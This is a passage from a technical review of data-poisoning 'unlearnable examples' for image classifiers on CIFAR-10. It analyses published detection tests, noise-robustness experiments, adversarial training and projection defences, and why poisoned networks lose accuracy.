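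Err-min(S) doesn't follow this pattern. Its score hardly changes between 60% and 20% poisoned, then drops by more than 21 points when there is no poison. To reach 70.73% with 20% of the data poisoned, the network must have classified at least 63% of the clean validation images correctly, even if it made no errors on the poisoned ones, which is well above the 49.08% it achieved when every image was clean. Zhu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination and don't discuss this result, so it could be an effect of the noise on training or an unusual run.

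The 60% rule may not hold for weaker poisons. CP scored only 81.31% when it covered the whole dataset. Using that score instead of 100% in the formula gives an estimate of 68.4% for a dataset that is 60% poisoned, just under the threshold. Zhu and colleagues note that these poisons work only when they cover all the training data, so failing to detect a small poisoned share matters less for the trained model's accuracy. It still matters to someone checking whether a dataset contains photographs that their owners tried to protect.

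### Why the test misses CUDA

The shift test suits poisons that add a pattern to the picture. If *x* is the picture, δ the noise and *b* the shift, then

(*x* + δ) + *b* = (*x* + *b*) + δ.

The noise on the shifted picture is the same as the noise on the original, at least where no pixel saturates. CUDA instead replaces *x* with *s* ∗ *x*, where *s* is the blur filter for the image's class. The cue is how the filter spreads the picture's own edges, so the blur leaves almost no trace in evenly coloured areas, whereas added noise is present there too.

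CUDA's low scores in the shift test must depend on what the shift does to the blur, as well as on the absence of separate noise. Without clipping, a shifted CUDA image would still contain its blur, and a network could learn it, as one did from ordinary CUDA images in Kim and Sandoval-Segura's swap test.

Suppose an edge separates an area of brightness 0.3 from one of 0.7. A weak blur might turn it into the sequence 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, with one intermediate value, and a strong blur into 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, with three. After adding 0.5 and clipping, the weak blur becomes 0.8, 1, 1 and the strong blur becomes 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1. A network trained on these images could learn that one intermediate value indicates the class with the strong blur. In an unshifted validation image, however, one intermediate value indicates the weak blur, so the network would choose the wrong class. (Real CUDA filters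 are two-dimensional and more varied, but clipping can distort their effect on edges in the same way.)

Added noise avoids this problem. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.06 because of the noise, they still differ by 0.06 after the shift unless one of them saturates. So the network learns the same difference that later appears in the unshifted image.

For the same reason, the CUDA scores suggest that Zhu and colleagues validated on unshifted images. If the validation images had been shifted and clipped like the training images, the network should have been able to use whatever remained of the blur and the picture. A shift of +0.5 preserves the dark pixels and a shift of −0.5 preserves the bright ones, so at least one of the two should have left plenty to learn from. But both scores were low, and below the corresponding scores for clean CIFAR-10. A mismatch between training and validation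 images can explain this, because the network would learn the blur as it appears after clipping, learn little from the pictures, and then fail when the blur looks different.

A low score in this test can therefore have two opposite causes. On clean data, the network learns from the pictures but recognises them less well after the shift. On CUDA data, it may learn a cue that no longer appears in the same form in the validation images. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to detect CUDA would also classify clean CIFAR-10 as poisoned.

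Zhu and colleagues nevertheless state that a shift of −0.5 detects all the unlearnable datasets they tested. That is true only if CUDA is excluded because of its strength. Simple-network detection did detect CUDA, so running both detectors would have identified all 30 poisoned datasets, but it would also have produced the false alarms of each.

### Detectors since 2023

*Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (2025) introduces the Edge Pixel-based Detector, designed specifically for poisons like CUDA. It uses edge pixels, where brightness changes abruptly, which makes sense because blurring weakens edges. The paper also proposes two new convolution-based poisons to test the method more broadly. Once the detector identifies such a poison, a defence called COIN disrupts the class-specific blur by randomly resampling the image, interpolating new pixel values from their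 neighbours.

An edge-based detector looks for a visible property of the images instead of testing what a network can learn from them. It therefore has a good chance of catching the poison that the shift test misses, but it is less suitable for additive noise, which doesn't blur the picture. Images blurred for ordinary reasons, such as poor focus, might also cause false alarms. CUDA's filters differ between classes, so a detector could reduce this risk by checking whether the amount of blur depends on the label.

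Iterative filtering, a method from 2024, tries to identify individual poisoned images in a mixed dataset. It relies on the observation that a network trained on both clean and poisoned images adapts to the poisoned ones faster. The method uses additional classes to train a model to classify the poisoned images correctly while misclassifying the clean ones, and it refines the separation over several rounds. The measure of success is the average of the error rate on clean images and the error rate on poisoned images.

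This addresses a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their detectors, which assess whole datasets rather than individual images. The shift test gives a single accuracy figure, so it can't show which 40% of a dataset to remove. Filtering could, and it might still work when the poisoned share is too small to push overall accuracy above 70%. But filtering depends on the network learning the poisoned images first, so a poison that the network learns as slowly as the pictures would be hard to filter out.

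## What does adding large random noise show?

All seven poisoned networks in Appendix D.3 tolerated a constant shift of 0.5, but some failed under a random disturbance about a quarter of that size. In their last two test sets, Zhu and colleagues again presented the poison's noise without the picture, but added a random value to each pixel. In one set, this value is either +32/255 or −32/255, which is four times the poison budget. In the other, it is drawn uniformly from between those limits.

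The table gives the percentage of these images that each network assigned to the noise's class.

| Poison | Either +32/255 or −32/255 | Anywhere in between |
|---|---|---|
| Random(C) | 17.96 | 32.17 |
| Region-4 | 75.58 | 97.74 |
| Region-16 | 78.78 | 98.25 |
| Err-min(S) | 84.84 | 89.38 |
| Err-min(C) | 99.20 | 99.98 |
| NTGA | 11.10 | 15.24 |
| AR | 10.14 | 12.65 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "these poisons are still learnable" and that their link with the labels is very hard to destroy. They single out the four region and error-minimising poisons as robust, and the scores support this. The scores for the other three don't fit the conclusion, and the appendix doesn't discuss them. The NTGA and AR networks each recognised at least 99.98% of the noises without the two-valued disturbance, but did hardly better than guessing on the same noises with it.

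(Despite the wording of the printed formulas, the calculations below assume that each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image gets its own random value.)

A score near 10% doesn't show how a network failed. The network might have scattered its answers over all ten classes or given the same answer to almost every image. Random(C) has only ten noise patterns, so its 17.96% could come from two classes that the network recognised most of the time and eight that it nearly always missed. Showing the networks the random disturbance without the poison would show whether they have a default answer, but the appendix doesn't include this control.

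### Why random values do more harm than a constant

In the four-pixel example, a constant shift cancels out of the checker sum, but a separate random value for each pixel usually doesn't. The class 1 noise has a checker sum of +0.12. If we add either +0.125 or −0.125 to each pixel, the sum changes by one of five amounts:

| Change in the checker sum | Probability | New sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
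| −0.50 | 1/16 | −0.38 | class 2 |
| −0.25 | 4/16 | −0.13 | class 2 |
| 0 | 6/16 | +0.12 | class 1 |
| +0.25 | 4/16 | +0.37 | class 1 |
| +0.50 | 1/16 | +0.62 | class 1 |

The network is therefore right in 11 cases out of 16, or 69% of the time, where guessing between two classes gives 50%.

A larger image makes the task much easier. The poison's contribution to the sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the random contribution grows only with the square root of that number, because positive and negative values partly cancel. If the checker pattern covered all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the poison would contribute about 96 and the random values typically about 7, so the sum would almost always identify the class.

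### How much of the signal survives

The same reasoning applies to Random(C). The paper doesn't include this calculation, but it uses the linear rule from the paper's proof, which multiplies the image by each class's pattern, value by value, and adds up the products. With *d* values per image, poison strength ε and a disturbance of typical size σ, the correct pattern's score is *d*ε² from the poison plus a random part of typical size √*d* · εσ. Their ratio is

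*d*ε² / (√*d* · εσ) = √*d* · ε/σ = √3072 × 8/32 ≈ 14.

To choose the right class, the rule must also score the correct pattern higher than the others. The random parts of two scores vary separately, which reduces the margin between them to about 10 times its typical variation, but chance almost never closes a gap that large. The label is therefore fully recoverable from the disturbed Random(C) noise, even though the network recovered it only 17.96% of the time.

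Noise that can take any value between the limits has a typical size of about 18.5/255 instead of 32/255, which is smaller by a factor of √3. This raises the ratio from 14 to 24, but the Random(C) network still reached only 32.17%.

The linear rule has an advantage because it is given the exact position of each pattern, whereas cropping and mirroring moved the pattern around during the network's training. But a rule that tried every small shift and mirror image of all ten patterns would still be right almost every time, because a margin of 10 is large enough to keep errors rare even across a few thousand comparisons.

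Even large random noise leaves most of the poison's signal intact because random values rarely line up with the poison. A disturbance computed to oppose the poison could cancel it completely at a strength of only 8/255, so surviving random noise does not show that the poisons are hard to destroy in general.

### Why a network could miss a signal that is still there

A photograph interferes with the linear rule more than this random disturbance does. An evenly mid-grey picture typically changes the correct score for Random(C) by about 0.87, while the disturbance changes it by about 0.22. But the Random(C) network recognised the noise in every poisoned photograph and failed when random values replaced the photograph.

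The smoothness of photographs may explain this. A filter that subtracts one pixel from the next removes most of a photograph and keeps fine-grained noise, so it is good at finding Random(C) noise, and training on poisoned photographs would encourage it. Random values are not smooth, so subtracting one from another leaves a typical difference of about 0.18, compared with at most 0.06 from the poison. The network could combine many such differences to recover the class, but its training did not require it to do so under this much disturbance.

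Region noise is easier to recover because nearby pixels carry the same tint. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give each patch a side of 32/√*k* pixels, so the patches in Region-16 measure 8 by 8. Averaging 64 pixels reduces a random disturbance of ±32/255 to a typical size of 4/255 (since 32/√64 = 4), half the strength of the poison. A network that averages over a neighbourhood, as the later layers of a ResNet-18 can, benefits from this reduction without having to learn the whole pattern.

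Region-16 and Random(C) both change every value by the full 8/255, so they are equally strong overall and have the same ratio of 14. The difference between 78.78% and 17.96% must therefore come from how easily this network recovers each pattern.

Averaging doesn't explain all the region results. Region-4's patches have four times the area of Region-16's, so averaging over them cuts the two-valued disturbance to about 2/255, but the Region-4 network scored slightly lower. It may rely more on the borders between patches than on their average tint. The difference is also only about three points, from single runs. Region-64 would be a more informative test because averaging over its 4-by-4 patches reduces the disturbance only to the strength of the poison itself. If local averaging matters, the Region-64 score should be clearly lower than the other two.

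### Similar noises and high scores don't go together

Sample-wise poisons can also be checked using the cosine similarities that Zhu and colleagues measured, which indicate how much class information the average noise of each class contains. Suppose a linear rule classifies the disturbed noise by comparing it with those averages. The margin over a wrong class is then at most about 14 × √(*g*/2) times its typical random variation, where *g* is the similarity within a class minus the similarity between classes. The real margins may be smaller, because the formula leaves out ordinary differences between noises of the same class and assumes that the noise uses the full budget everywhere.

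| Poison | *g* | Largest margin | Network's score (%), two-valued disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random(C) | about 1 | 9.8 | 17.96 |
| NTGA | 0.5440 | 7.2 | 11.10 |
| Err-min(S) | 0.1208 | 3.4 | 84.84 |
| AR | 0.0013 | 0.4 | 10.14 |

If the network's score measured the available information, the first three would rank in almost the reverse order. The linear rule's margin is about twice as large for NTGA noise as for Err-min(S), but the NTGA network was close to chance while the Err-min(S) network was right most of the time. The margin would still be slightly larger for NTGA even if its noise had only half the assumed strength.

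One possible reason is that error-minimising noise suits the network being tested. The helper network was probably also a ResNet-18, so the optimisation would have favoured patterns that ResNet-18s respond to strongly. Zhu and colleagues also made error-minimising noise with VGG16, a different image network. Repeating the random-noise test with that noise would show how much the match between helper and victim contributes.

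AR needs a separate explanation because its classes differ in how neighbouring values relate, and random noise damages these relationships more than it damages single pixel values. In the four-pixel version of AR noise, neighbours are equal in class 1 and opposite in class 2, so their product is about +0.001 or −0.001 respectively. The product of two random values of ±32/255 is about 0.016 in size, which makes the disturbance 16 times as strong as the cue, compared with only four times for a single pixel.

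A full-size image contains nearly 3,000 pairs of horizontal neighbours. Averaging over them would give a signal roughly 3 times the typical random variation, enough to tell these two classes apart most of the time. Real AR noise has ten classes, and their rules differ less than these two opposite rules do. The AR network's 10.14% may therefore reflect a loss of information as well as a failure to use what remained.

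For Random(C) and probably NTGA, the low scores show only that these networks couldn't recognise the noise under a disturbance absent from their training. Design B would test whether a network could learn to do so. An experimenter would add fresh random values to the poisoned training images, train a new ResNet-18, and test it on disturbed noise and on clean pictures. High accuracy on the noise would confirm that it remained learnable. Low accuracy on the noise but high accuracy on the pictures would mean that the disturbance had led the network to learn from the pictures instead.

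### Disturbing the images during training

Recent work on augmentation shows why a failure in testing doesn't settle what happens in training. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 until it depended on the poison. They then froze the network and searched for combinations of image transformations, such as shearing and blurring, that raised its loss without changing the picture too much. So far the method resembles the random-noise test, since it looks for disturbances that make a poisoned network fail.

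Dang and colleagues then trained new networks on the transformed images. With ordinary training, the networks reached high training accuracy, but clean test accuracy stayed near 25%. They found that some of the randomly selected transformations were too weak to remove the poison, so the networks continued to learn it. Results improved when they made several transformed copies of each image and, in the first phase of training, used only the copy with the highest loss. A ResNet-18 then reached 80.0% clean accuracy on error-minimising data and 85.88% on NTGA data. Choosing transformations at random from the same set, with the same training procedure, gave 77.29% and 80.28%, respectively.

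Their search covers up to 18 operations, but not additive random noise. The three earlier augmentation defences they compare don't use it either, relying instead on operations such as JPEG compression, greyscale conversion and shuffling the colour channels. The good result on NTGA therefore doesn't show that random noise would work as well.

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) tests the robustness of its own poison by adding Gaussian noise of strength 4 to each image during training. The paper reports that this and other common augmentations had "minimal influence" on the poison. If the strength is in units of 1/255, as seems likely, the noise is an eighth the size of the disturbance in Appendix D.3 and half the usual poison budget. For a poison like Random(C), the corresponding ratio would be about 111 instead of 14, so the failure of such weak noise to remove a poison is little evidence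 of what stronger noise would do.

*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports accuracies for a random-noise defence, apparently with contrastive learning. This method trains a network on unlabelled images, typically by having it recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. In the table, TAP is error-maximising noise aimed at a chosen wrong class, and TUE and T-AAP are two other poisons. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

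| Training data | No defence | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.18 | 90.49 |
| Error-minimising | 89.31 | 89.97 |
| TAP | 76.66 | 61.96 |
| TUE | 88.31 | 84.29 |
| T-AAP | 48.61 | 59.11 |
| The paper's own poison | 38.61 | 40.34 |

Random noise raised accuracy by more than ten points on T-AAP, hardly changed it on the paper's own poison, and lowered it by almost 15 points on TAP. Adding random noise can evidently make a poison more harmful, perhaps by hiding fine details of the picture while leaving the poison recognisable. The result for error-minimising noise is uninformative because that poison barely affected contrastive learning. The training also used no labels, so it didn't directly teach the network the link between noise and label that Appendix D.3 tests. These results therefore can't replace an experiment with ordinary supervised training.

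The noise closest in size and form to that in Appendix D.3 comes from research on other kinds of poison. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied attacks that alter only 1% of the training images, by up to 16/255, to make a network misclassify a chosen target. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and added new random noise to the images at every step. At the strongest setting, they used the same two forms of noise as Appendix D.3, with the same limit of 32/255, and also Gaussian noise of that strength.

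| Noise during training | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 93.50 |
| Either +32/255 or −32/255 | 5 | 89.31 |
| Anywhere in between | 0 | 91.61 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 89.46 |

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman argue that these attacks depend on precisely adjusted images that raise the training loss in a small region, so even a slight disturbance makes them ineffective. This argument doesn't apply to error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss and appears on every image. But the accuracies show that a ResNet-18 can still learn photographs well under this much random noise, with accuracy only two to four points lower. If a network trained on Random(C) with the same random noise added still failed on clean pictures, that added noise alone couldn't explain the failure.

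Someone making a poison can also prepare it for random noise. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds random values of up to 4/255 while computing error-minimising noise, so that the noise keeps the helper's loss low despite the disturbance. Under adversarial training with the same limit, a network reached 30.26% clean accuracy on this poison, compared with 37.90% on a version made without the random values and 46.72% on REM. Most of the poison's strength came from adversarial training of the helper, since clean accuracy rose to about 89% without it. The paper tests random values only as part of making the poison, so it doesn't show how a network would fare with large random noise in its own training.

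## Does learnable noise explain the loss of accuracy?

The noise must cause the loss of accuracy, because it is the only difference between the poisoned dataset and the clean one. The usual explanation of how is that the network learns the noise because the noise predicts the label, and the remaining error is then too small for the network to learn enough about the pictures.

The link between noise and label is the best-supported part of this account. Random noise does little harm to a network's accuracy when it is independent of the label, but severe harm when each class has its own pattern. The synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues also lowers accuracy, even though it is generated without using the pictures. It is harder to show that noise lowers accuracy because the network learns it instead of the pictures.

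### Removing the noise

If the network fails because it learned the noise, disrupting the noise during training should restore accuracy. Adversarial training is the standard way to do this. At every step, it searches within a set distance of each training image for the version that most increases the network's loss, and trains on that version. Zhu and colleagues varied this distance, called the defence budget, on three versions of CIFAR-10 poisoned at 8/255. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

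| Defence budget | Region-16 | Err-min(S) | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.86 | 10.09 | 25.30 |
| 2/255 | 29.57 | 10.13 | 28.50 |
| 3/255 | 50.09 | 18.64 | 33.74 |
| 4/255 | 72.13 | 69.92 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 77.03 | 76.53 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 72.65 | 72.13 | 72.19 |
| 16/255 | 62.78 | 61.70 | 53.34 |

Adversarial training at 6/255 gives 76.53% accuracy on Err-min(S), well below the 95% or so of a normal ResNet-18. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data too, and the three poisons score within about half a point of each other at both 6/255 and 8/255, so 76.53% is probably close to the most this training could achieve. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, adversarial training at 8/255 gave 80.59% on clean data and 80.21% on error-minimising data, so almost none of the poison's effect remained.

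This recovery at 8/255 is weak evidence for the usual account of how the poison works. If the defence budget is at least as large as the poison budget, the clean image lies inside the region that adversarial training searches around the poisoned one. A network that classifies everything in that region correctly must also classify the clean image correctly. Zhu and colleagues support this point with a 2021 theorem by Tao and colleagues, which shows that the loss on clean data can't exceed the worst-case loss on the poisoned data. The theorem holds however the poison works.

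Recovery at smaller budgets is more informative, because the theorem doesn't apply there. Zhu and colleagues explain it by the gap between the two budgets. A poison of 8/255 exceeds a defence of 6/255 by only 2/255, and noise that faint doesn't make CIFAR-10 fully separable by a linear model. But with a defence of 4/255 the gap is 4/255, and a linear model fits 99.87% of the images carrying Err-min(S) noise of that size. By the same reasoning, that defence should fail, yet it restored accuracy to 69.92%.

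They also prove that a poison with four times the defence budget can keep the data linearly separable throughout adversarial training, and they take the failure of the 2/255 defence as confirmation. The theorem requires that

e^(−*d*ε²/8) + e^(−*d*/50) ≤ 1/(2*NC*),

where ε is the defence budget, *d* the number of pixel values, *N* the number of images and *C* the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 the right-hand side is one in a million, so ε would have to be at least about 48/255, and the poison about 194/255. The theorem therefore can't account for what happened at 2/255.

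The threshold varies between papers. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a network trained on error-minimising noise reached 87.04% accuracy with adversarial training at only 2/255, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 10.13%. Zhu and colleagues turned off cropping and mirroring for this experiment. Their poison was also stronger under ordinary training, leaving accuracy at 10.09%, compared with 24.82% in the other paper. For REM, the two papers' results at 2/255 are much closer (28.50% and 29.01%).

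### Removing ten directions

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a more targeted method, orthogonal projection, which removes the ten directions that a linear model trained on the poisoned images relies on. The model's ten sets of weights, one for each class, span these directions. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, then

*x*ᵣ = (*I* − *QQ*ᵀ)*x*

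is the image *x* with those ten directions removed and the other 3,062 left intact. A ResNet-18 then trains normally on the result. Adversarial training changes the whole way in which a network learns, whereas projection changes only the data, and only slightly. The table compares both methods with ordinary training.

| Training data | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
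| Clean | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03 | 86.36 | 90.37 |
| Err-min(C) | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| Yu's synthetic noise | 25.75 | 86.18 | 87.99 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| Region-4 | 10.32 | 85.74 | 86.87 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 84.85 | 82.21 |
| Err-min(S) | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| One-pixel with error-minimising | 20.11 | 12.22 | 39.43 |
| REM | 26.86 | 87.07 | 25.83 |
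| Error-maximising, targeted | 7.96 | 85.32 | 14.74 |
| AR | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |

For class-wise random noise, projection raises accuracy from 10.03% to 90.37%, about the same as for clean data after the same treatment. It removes the ten directions from which a linear model could most easily predict the label, and the network then learns from the images. This is the strongest evidence for the usual account, at least for class-wise noise.

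The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training within that limit can't reach the clean image from the poisoned one, and accuracy stays near chance. Projection has no such limit and restores accuracy to 87.94%. The poison works only as long as the cue survives.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the linear weights for REM, AR and error-maximising data resembled those from clean images. The linear model had missed the noise and learned from the images instead, so the projection removed the wrong directions. The failures at the bottom of the table therefore don't count against the usual account.

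Something similar happens to clean data when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100 the method removes 100 directions, which lowered clean accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. For images with class-wise random noise, the same method raised accuracy from 1.30% to 51.23%. The linear model's 100 directions probably captured the noise, so removing them left more of the picture intact than in the clean images.

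A simpler method is to subtract each class's average image from all its training images. This removes any noise that the whole class shares, but accuracy was only 13.05% for the synthetic noise and 12.62% for the one-pixel shortcut. The subtraction replaces one class-wise pattern with another, the negative of the class's average clean image, which test images don't contain.

### Useful features in a network that fails

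These experiments support the claim that learnable noise causes the loss of accuracy, but they don't show that the network learned only noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether it did. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned data for 60 passes and saved each one after every pass. A ResNet-18 ends in a single layer that turns 512 features into ten class scores. They froze everything except that layer in each saved network, then fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean training images. If the frozen features contain nothing about the pictures, the new layer shouldn't do better than one fitted on an untrained network with random weights, which reached 35.97% accuracy.

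The table shows the best result over all 60 passes.

| Network trained on | Accuracy with new last layer | Difference from untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, targeted | 69.99 | +34.02 |
| Random, class-wise | 66.79 | +30.82 |
| AR | 58.73 | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 57.12 | +21.15 |
| Region-4 | 48.09 | +12.12 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70 | +11.73 |
| Yu's synthetic noise | 43.31 | +7.34 |
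| REM | 41.02 | +5.05 |
| Err-min(S) | 39.56 | +3.59 |
| One-pixel with error-minimising | 38.98 | +3.01 |
| Err-min(C) | 34.09 | −1.88 |

Networks trained on six of the eleven poisons learned features that raised test accuracy by more than ten points. The small differences for other poisons are less convincing, because picking the best of 60 networks by test accuracy raises the score slightly by chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also note that every poisoned network had a lower test loss than the untrained one, and take this as further support. But the untrained network's loss of 2.379 was easy to beat, since giving all ten classes equal probability yields 2.303. Even the network trained on Err-min(C) had a lower loss than the untrained network, despite its lower accuracy.

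The timing of the best features matters as much as their quality. With error-maximising noise and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training, even though clean accuracy stayed low. The best features under AR and class-wise random noise appeared in the first few epochs, and later training degraded them. Zhu and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their learning curves, writing that the networks learn something useful "but quickly they are forgotten".

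So the claim that the noise displaces the picture is roughly right for error-minimising noise, where few useful features ever appear. For AR and random noise it is right about the end of training but not the beginning. For error-maximising noise it is wrong, since the final network still had features worth nearly 70%, and for NTGA it is at least doubtful. (NTGA was weak in this paper, so a stronger version might leave less.)

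A noise-learnability test can't distinguish these cases. In Appendix D.3, the networks trained on Random(C), Region-4, Err-min(S), Err-min(C), NTGA and AR each classified at least 99.98% of the noises correctly. The same six kinds of poison range from 34.09% to 66.79% in the table above.

The results also depend on the network. Trained on AR noise, a VGG-16 gained only 1.29 points over its untrained version and GoogLeNet lost 7.96. A vision transformer, which compares patches of the image instead of sliding filters across it, gained 23.13. Error-maximising noise left good features in all of these networks, with accuracies between 64.73% and 71.70%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was the only one of four poisons that left good features, with 87.06% accuracy against 32.05% for an untrained network. Class-wise random noise left features slightly worse than those of the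 untrained network.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues correctly conclude that someone could still extract a reasonable set of features from data its owner meant to protect, but doing so takes 5,000 clean images. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 clean images alone reached 68.78% accuracy, so anyone who has the images needed to retrain the last layer could do about as well without the poisoned network. This limits the practical threat but doesn't weaken the finding about what the network learned.

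### When some of the images are clean

Partly poisoned datasets also test whether learning the noise is enough to ruin a network. The shift test of Zhu and colleagues still detects a poison that covers 60% of the data. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a ResNet-18 trained with error-minimising noise on 60% of its images reached 87.07% accuracy on clean images, close to the 88.56% from training on the clean 40% alone. A poison can therefore be learnable and easy to detect while barely reducing accuracy.

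Zhu and colleagues trained on shifted images and validated on a mixture of clean and poisoned ones, while the other paper trained on unshifted images and tested on clean ones. The other paper also didn't measure noise-only accuracy in the mixed case. Nobody has shown that the same network follows the noise perfectly at 60% and still recognises the pictures.

The FGSM attack provides indirect evidence that it would. This attack moves every pixel a fixed small distance in whichever direction raises the loss. A network trained with the paper's own poison, PIL, on half the images scored 89.73% on clean test images, slightly better than the 87.69% of a network trained only on the clean half. Under an attack of 1/255, however, its accuracy fell to 45.33%, while the other network's fell only to 59.69%. The poison had changed how the network responds to faint patterns, although its accuracy on clean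 images didn't show this. All eight poisons in the comparison had this effect to some degree.

The usual account needs only a small correction to cover these results. Learnable noise ruins a network when nothing else in the training data requires it to learn the pictures. Noise on 60% of the images removes most of the error on those images, but the network can reduce its error on the others only by learning the pictures. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a related result for a poison applied to every training image of just one class. Accuracy fell mainly on that class and stayed roughly stable on the others.

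The paper formalises this with a short calculation. Let α be the poisoned share, *L*ᵤ the average loss on poisoned images and *L*꜀ the average loss on clean ones. One small training step with learning rate η changes the clean loss by

Δ*L*꜀ = −η [α ∇*L*꜀ · ∇*L*ᵤ + (1 − α) ‖∇*L*꜀‖²].

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero. The network then learns from the clean images as if the poisoned ones weren't there, but at 1 − α times the speed.

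To support the assumption, the paper trained networks on fully poisoned data and compared the gradients from clean and poisoned copies of the same images. After ten passes, the average cosine similarity was close to zero for every poison, with no value further from zero than −0.093. In the first passes it was often nowhere near zero:

| Pass | Err-min | REM | Error-maximising, targeted | NTGA | AR |
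|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.117 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| 2 | −0.000 | 0.869 | 0.999 | 0.425 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.226 | 0.971 |
| 6 | −0.044 | −0.115 | 0.274 | −0.025 | 0.471 |
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.006 | −0.017 | −0.062 | −0.039 |

A similarity near 1 means that the poisoned copy teaches the network almost the same thing as the clean one, presumably because the network doesn't yet respond to the noise. For AR this lasted about four passes, and for error-minimising noise it was over within the first. That fits the retrained last layers, where AR left good features from early in training and error-minimising noise left almost none. It also means that the theorem's assumption, which is supposed to hold throughout training, fails at the start for most of these poisons. (The measurements don't quite match the theorem in any case, since in a mixed dataset the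 clean and poisoned images are different photographs.)

If a network does learn something useful from poisoned images early in training, adding them to a few clean images should raise its clean accuracy. The next table uses the paper's own figures to check this. It shows clean accuracy when 90% of the images are poisoned, and the gain over the 68.78% reached by training on the clean 10% alone. SEP (self-ensemble protection) computes its noise from several snapshots of a network taken while it trains on clean data.

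| Poison on 90% of images | Clean accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Err-min | 70.37 | +1.6 |
| NTGA | 71.49 | +2.7 |
| Yu's synthetic noise | 74.30 | +5.5 |
| REM | 74.86 | +6.1 |
| PIL | 76.97 | +8.2 |
| AR | 79.55 | +10.8 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 80.40 | +11.6 |
| SEP | 82.47 | +13.7 |

These are apparently single runs, and some differ by several points for no obvious reason. REM, for example, scored 83.13% with 60% of the data poisoned and 86.93% with 70%. The small gains may be due to chance, but those for AR, error-maximising noise and SEP are too large to dismiss as chance. Apart from NTGA, the poisons also rank in much the same order as they do with retrained last layers, although the two papers used different methods. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* stresses how small the benefit is, since 45,000 images with PIL noise helped less than 5,000 additional clean ones.

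### Error-maximising noise

Error-maximising noise fits the usual account worst. Networks trained on it retain good features and often score below chance on clean images. While trying to defend against it, Zhu and colleagues also found that being able to detect the poison does not always go together with being harmed by it.

The second noise in their defence comes from a two-layer network that they adversarially trained on the poisoned data. One version of the noise raises that network's loss, and the other lowers it. The first two columns of numbers show how well simple models fit the resulting images, and the last shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on those images with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

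| Added noise | Linear model | Two-layer network | ResNet-18, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.48 | 98.52 | 14.23 |
| Loss-raising | 32.53 | 37.81 | 28.74 |
| Loss-lowering | 90.40 | 97.33 | 63.99 |

The first two headings correct an apparent mislabelling in the paper's table. The comparison holds with either set of headings, because the values in both columns change in the same direction.

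Neither simple model can detect the poison after loss-raising noise is added, yet clean accuracy reaches only 28.74%. Loss-lowering noise leaves the data as detectable as before and gives 63.99%. If simple, learnable noise were all that mattered, loss-raising noise should have given the higher accuracy.

Part of the explanation may be that simple models are a poor guide here. They fit images with the loss-raising noise less well than clean images, which they fit at 46.53% and 57.33%, so the noise also obscured the pictures from them. A ResNet-18 could still have learned a cue that a two-layer network can't. But this doesn't explain why the loss-lowering noise helped so much.

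The idea that error-maximising noise contains features of other classes does explain the loss of accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues argued that the noise that fools a trained network consists of real features, patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs but are too faint for people to notice. They trained a network on pictures whose labels matched only the added noise, and it then classified many clean photographs correctly. Fowl, Goldblum, Chiang and colleagues applied this argument to poisons in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021).

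The misleading version of the four-pixel example, in which the poison reverses the natural texture of the pictures, shows how the loss-lowering noise could then help. Suppose we add +0.04 times the checker pattern to every poisoned picture in class 1, and the opposite to class 2:

| Class 1 picture | Texture strength | Checker sum | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.01 | +0.04 | positive means class 1 |
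| Poisoned | −0.02 | −0.08 | negative means class 1 |
| Poisoned, with added noise | +0.02 | +0.08 | positive means class 1 |

The last two rows are equally easy for a linear model to separate, but clean accuracy is 0% after training on one and 100% after training on the other. In this example, clean accuracy depends on whether the learned cue agrees with the natural one. This can explain the real experiment only if the two-layer network had learned the natural direction. That isn't certain, because Zhu and colleagues trained the network on the poisoned images, though adversarial training may have made it rely less on the poison and more on the pictures.

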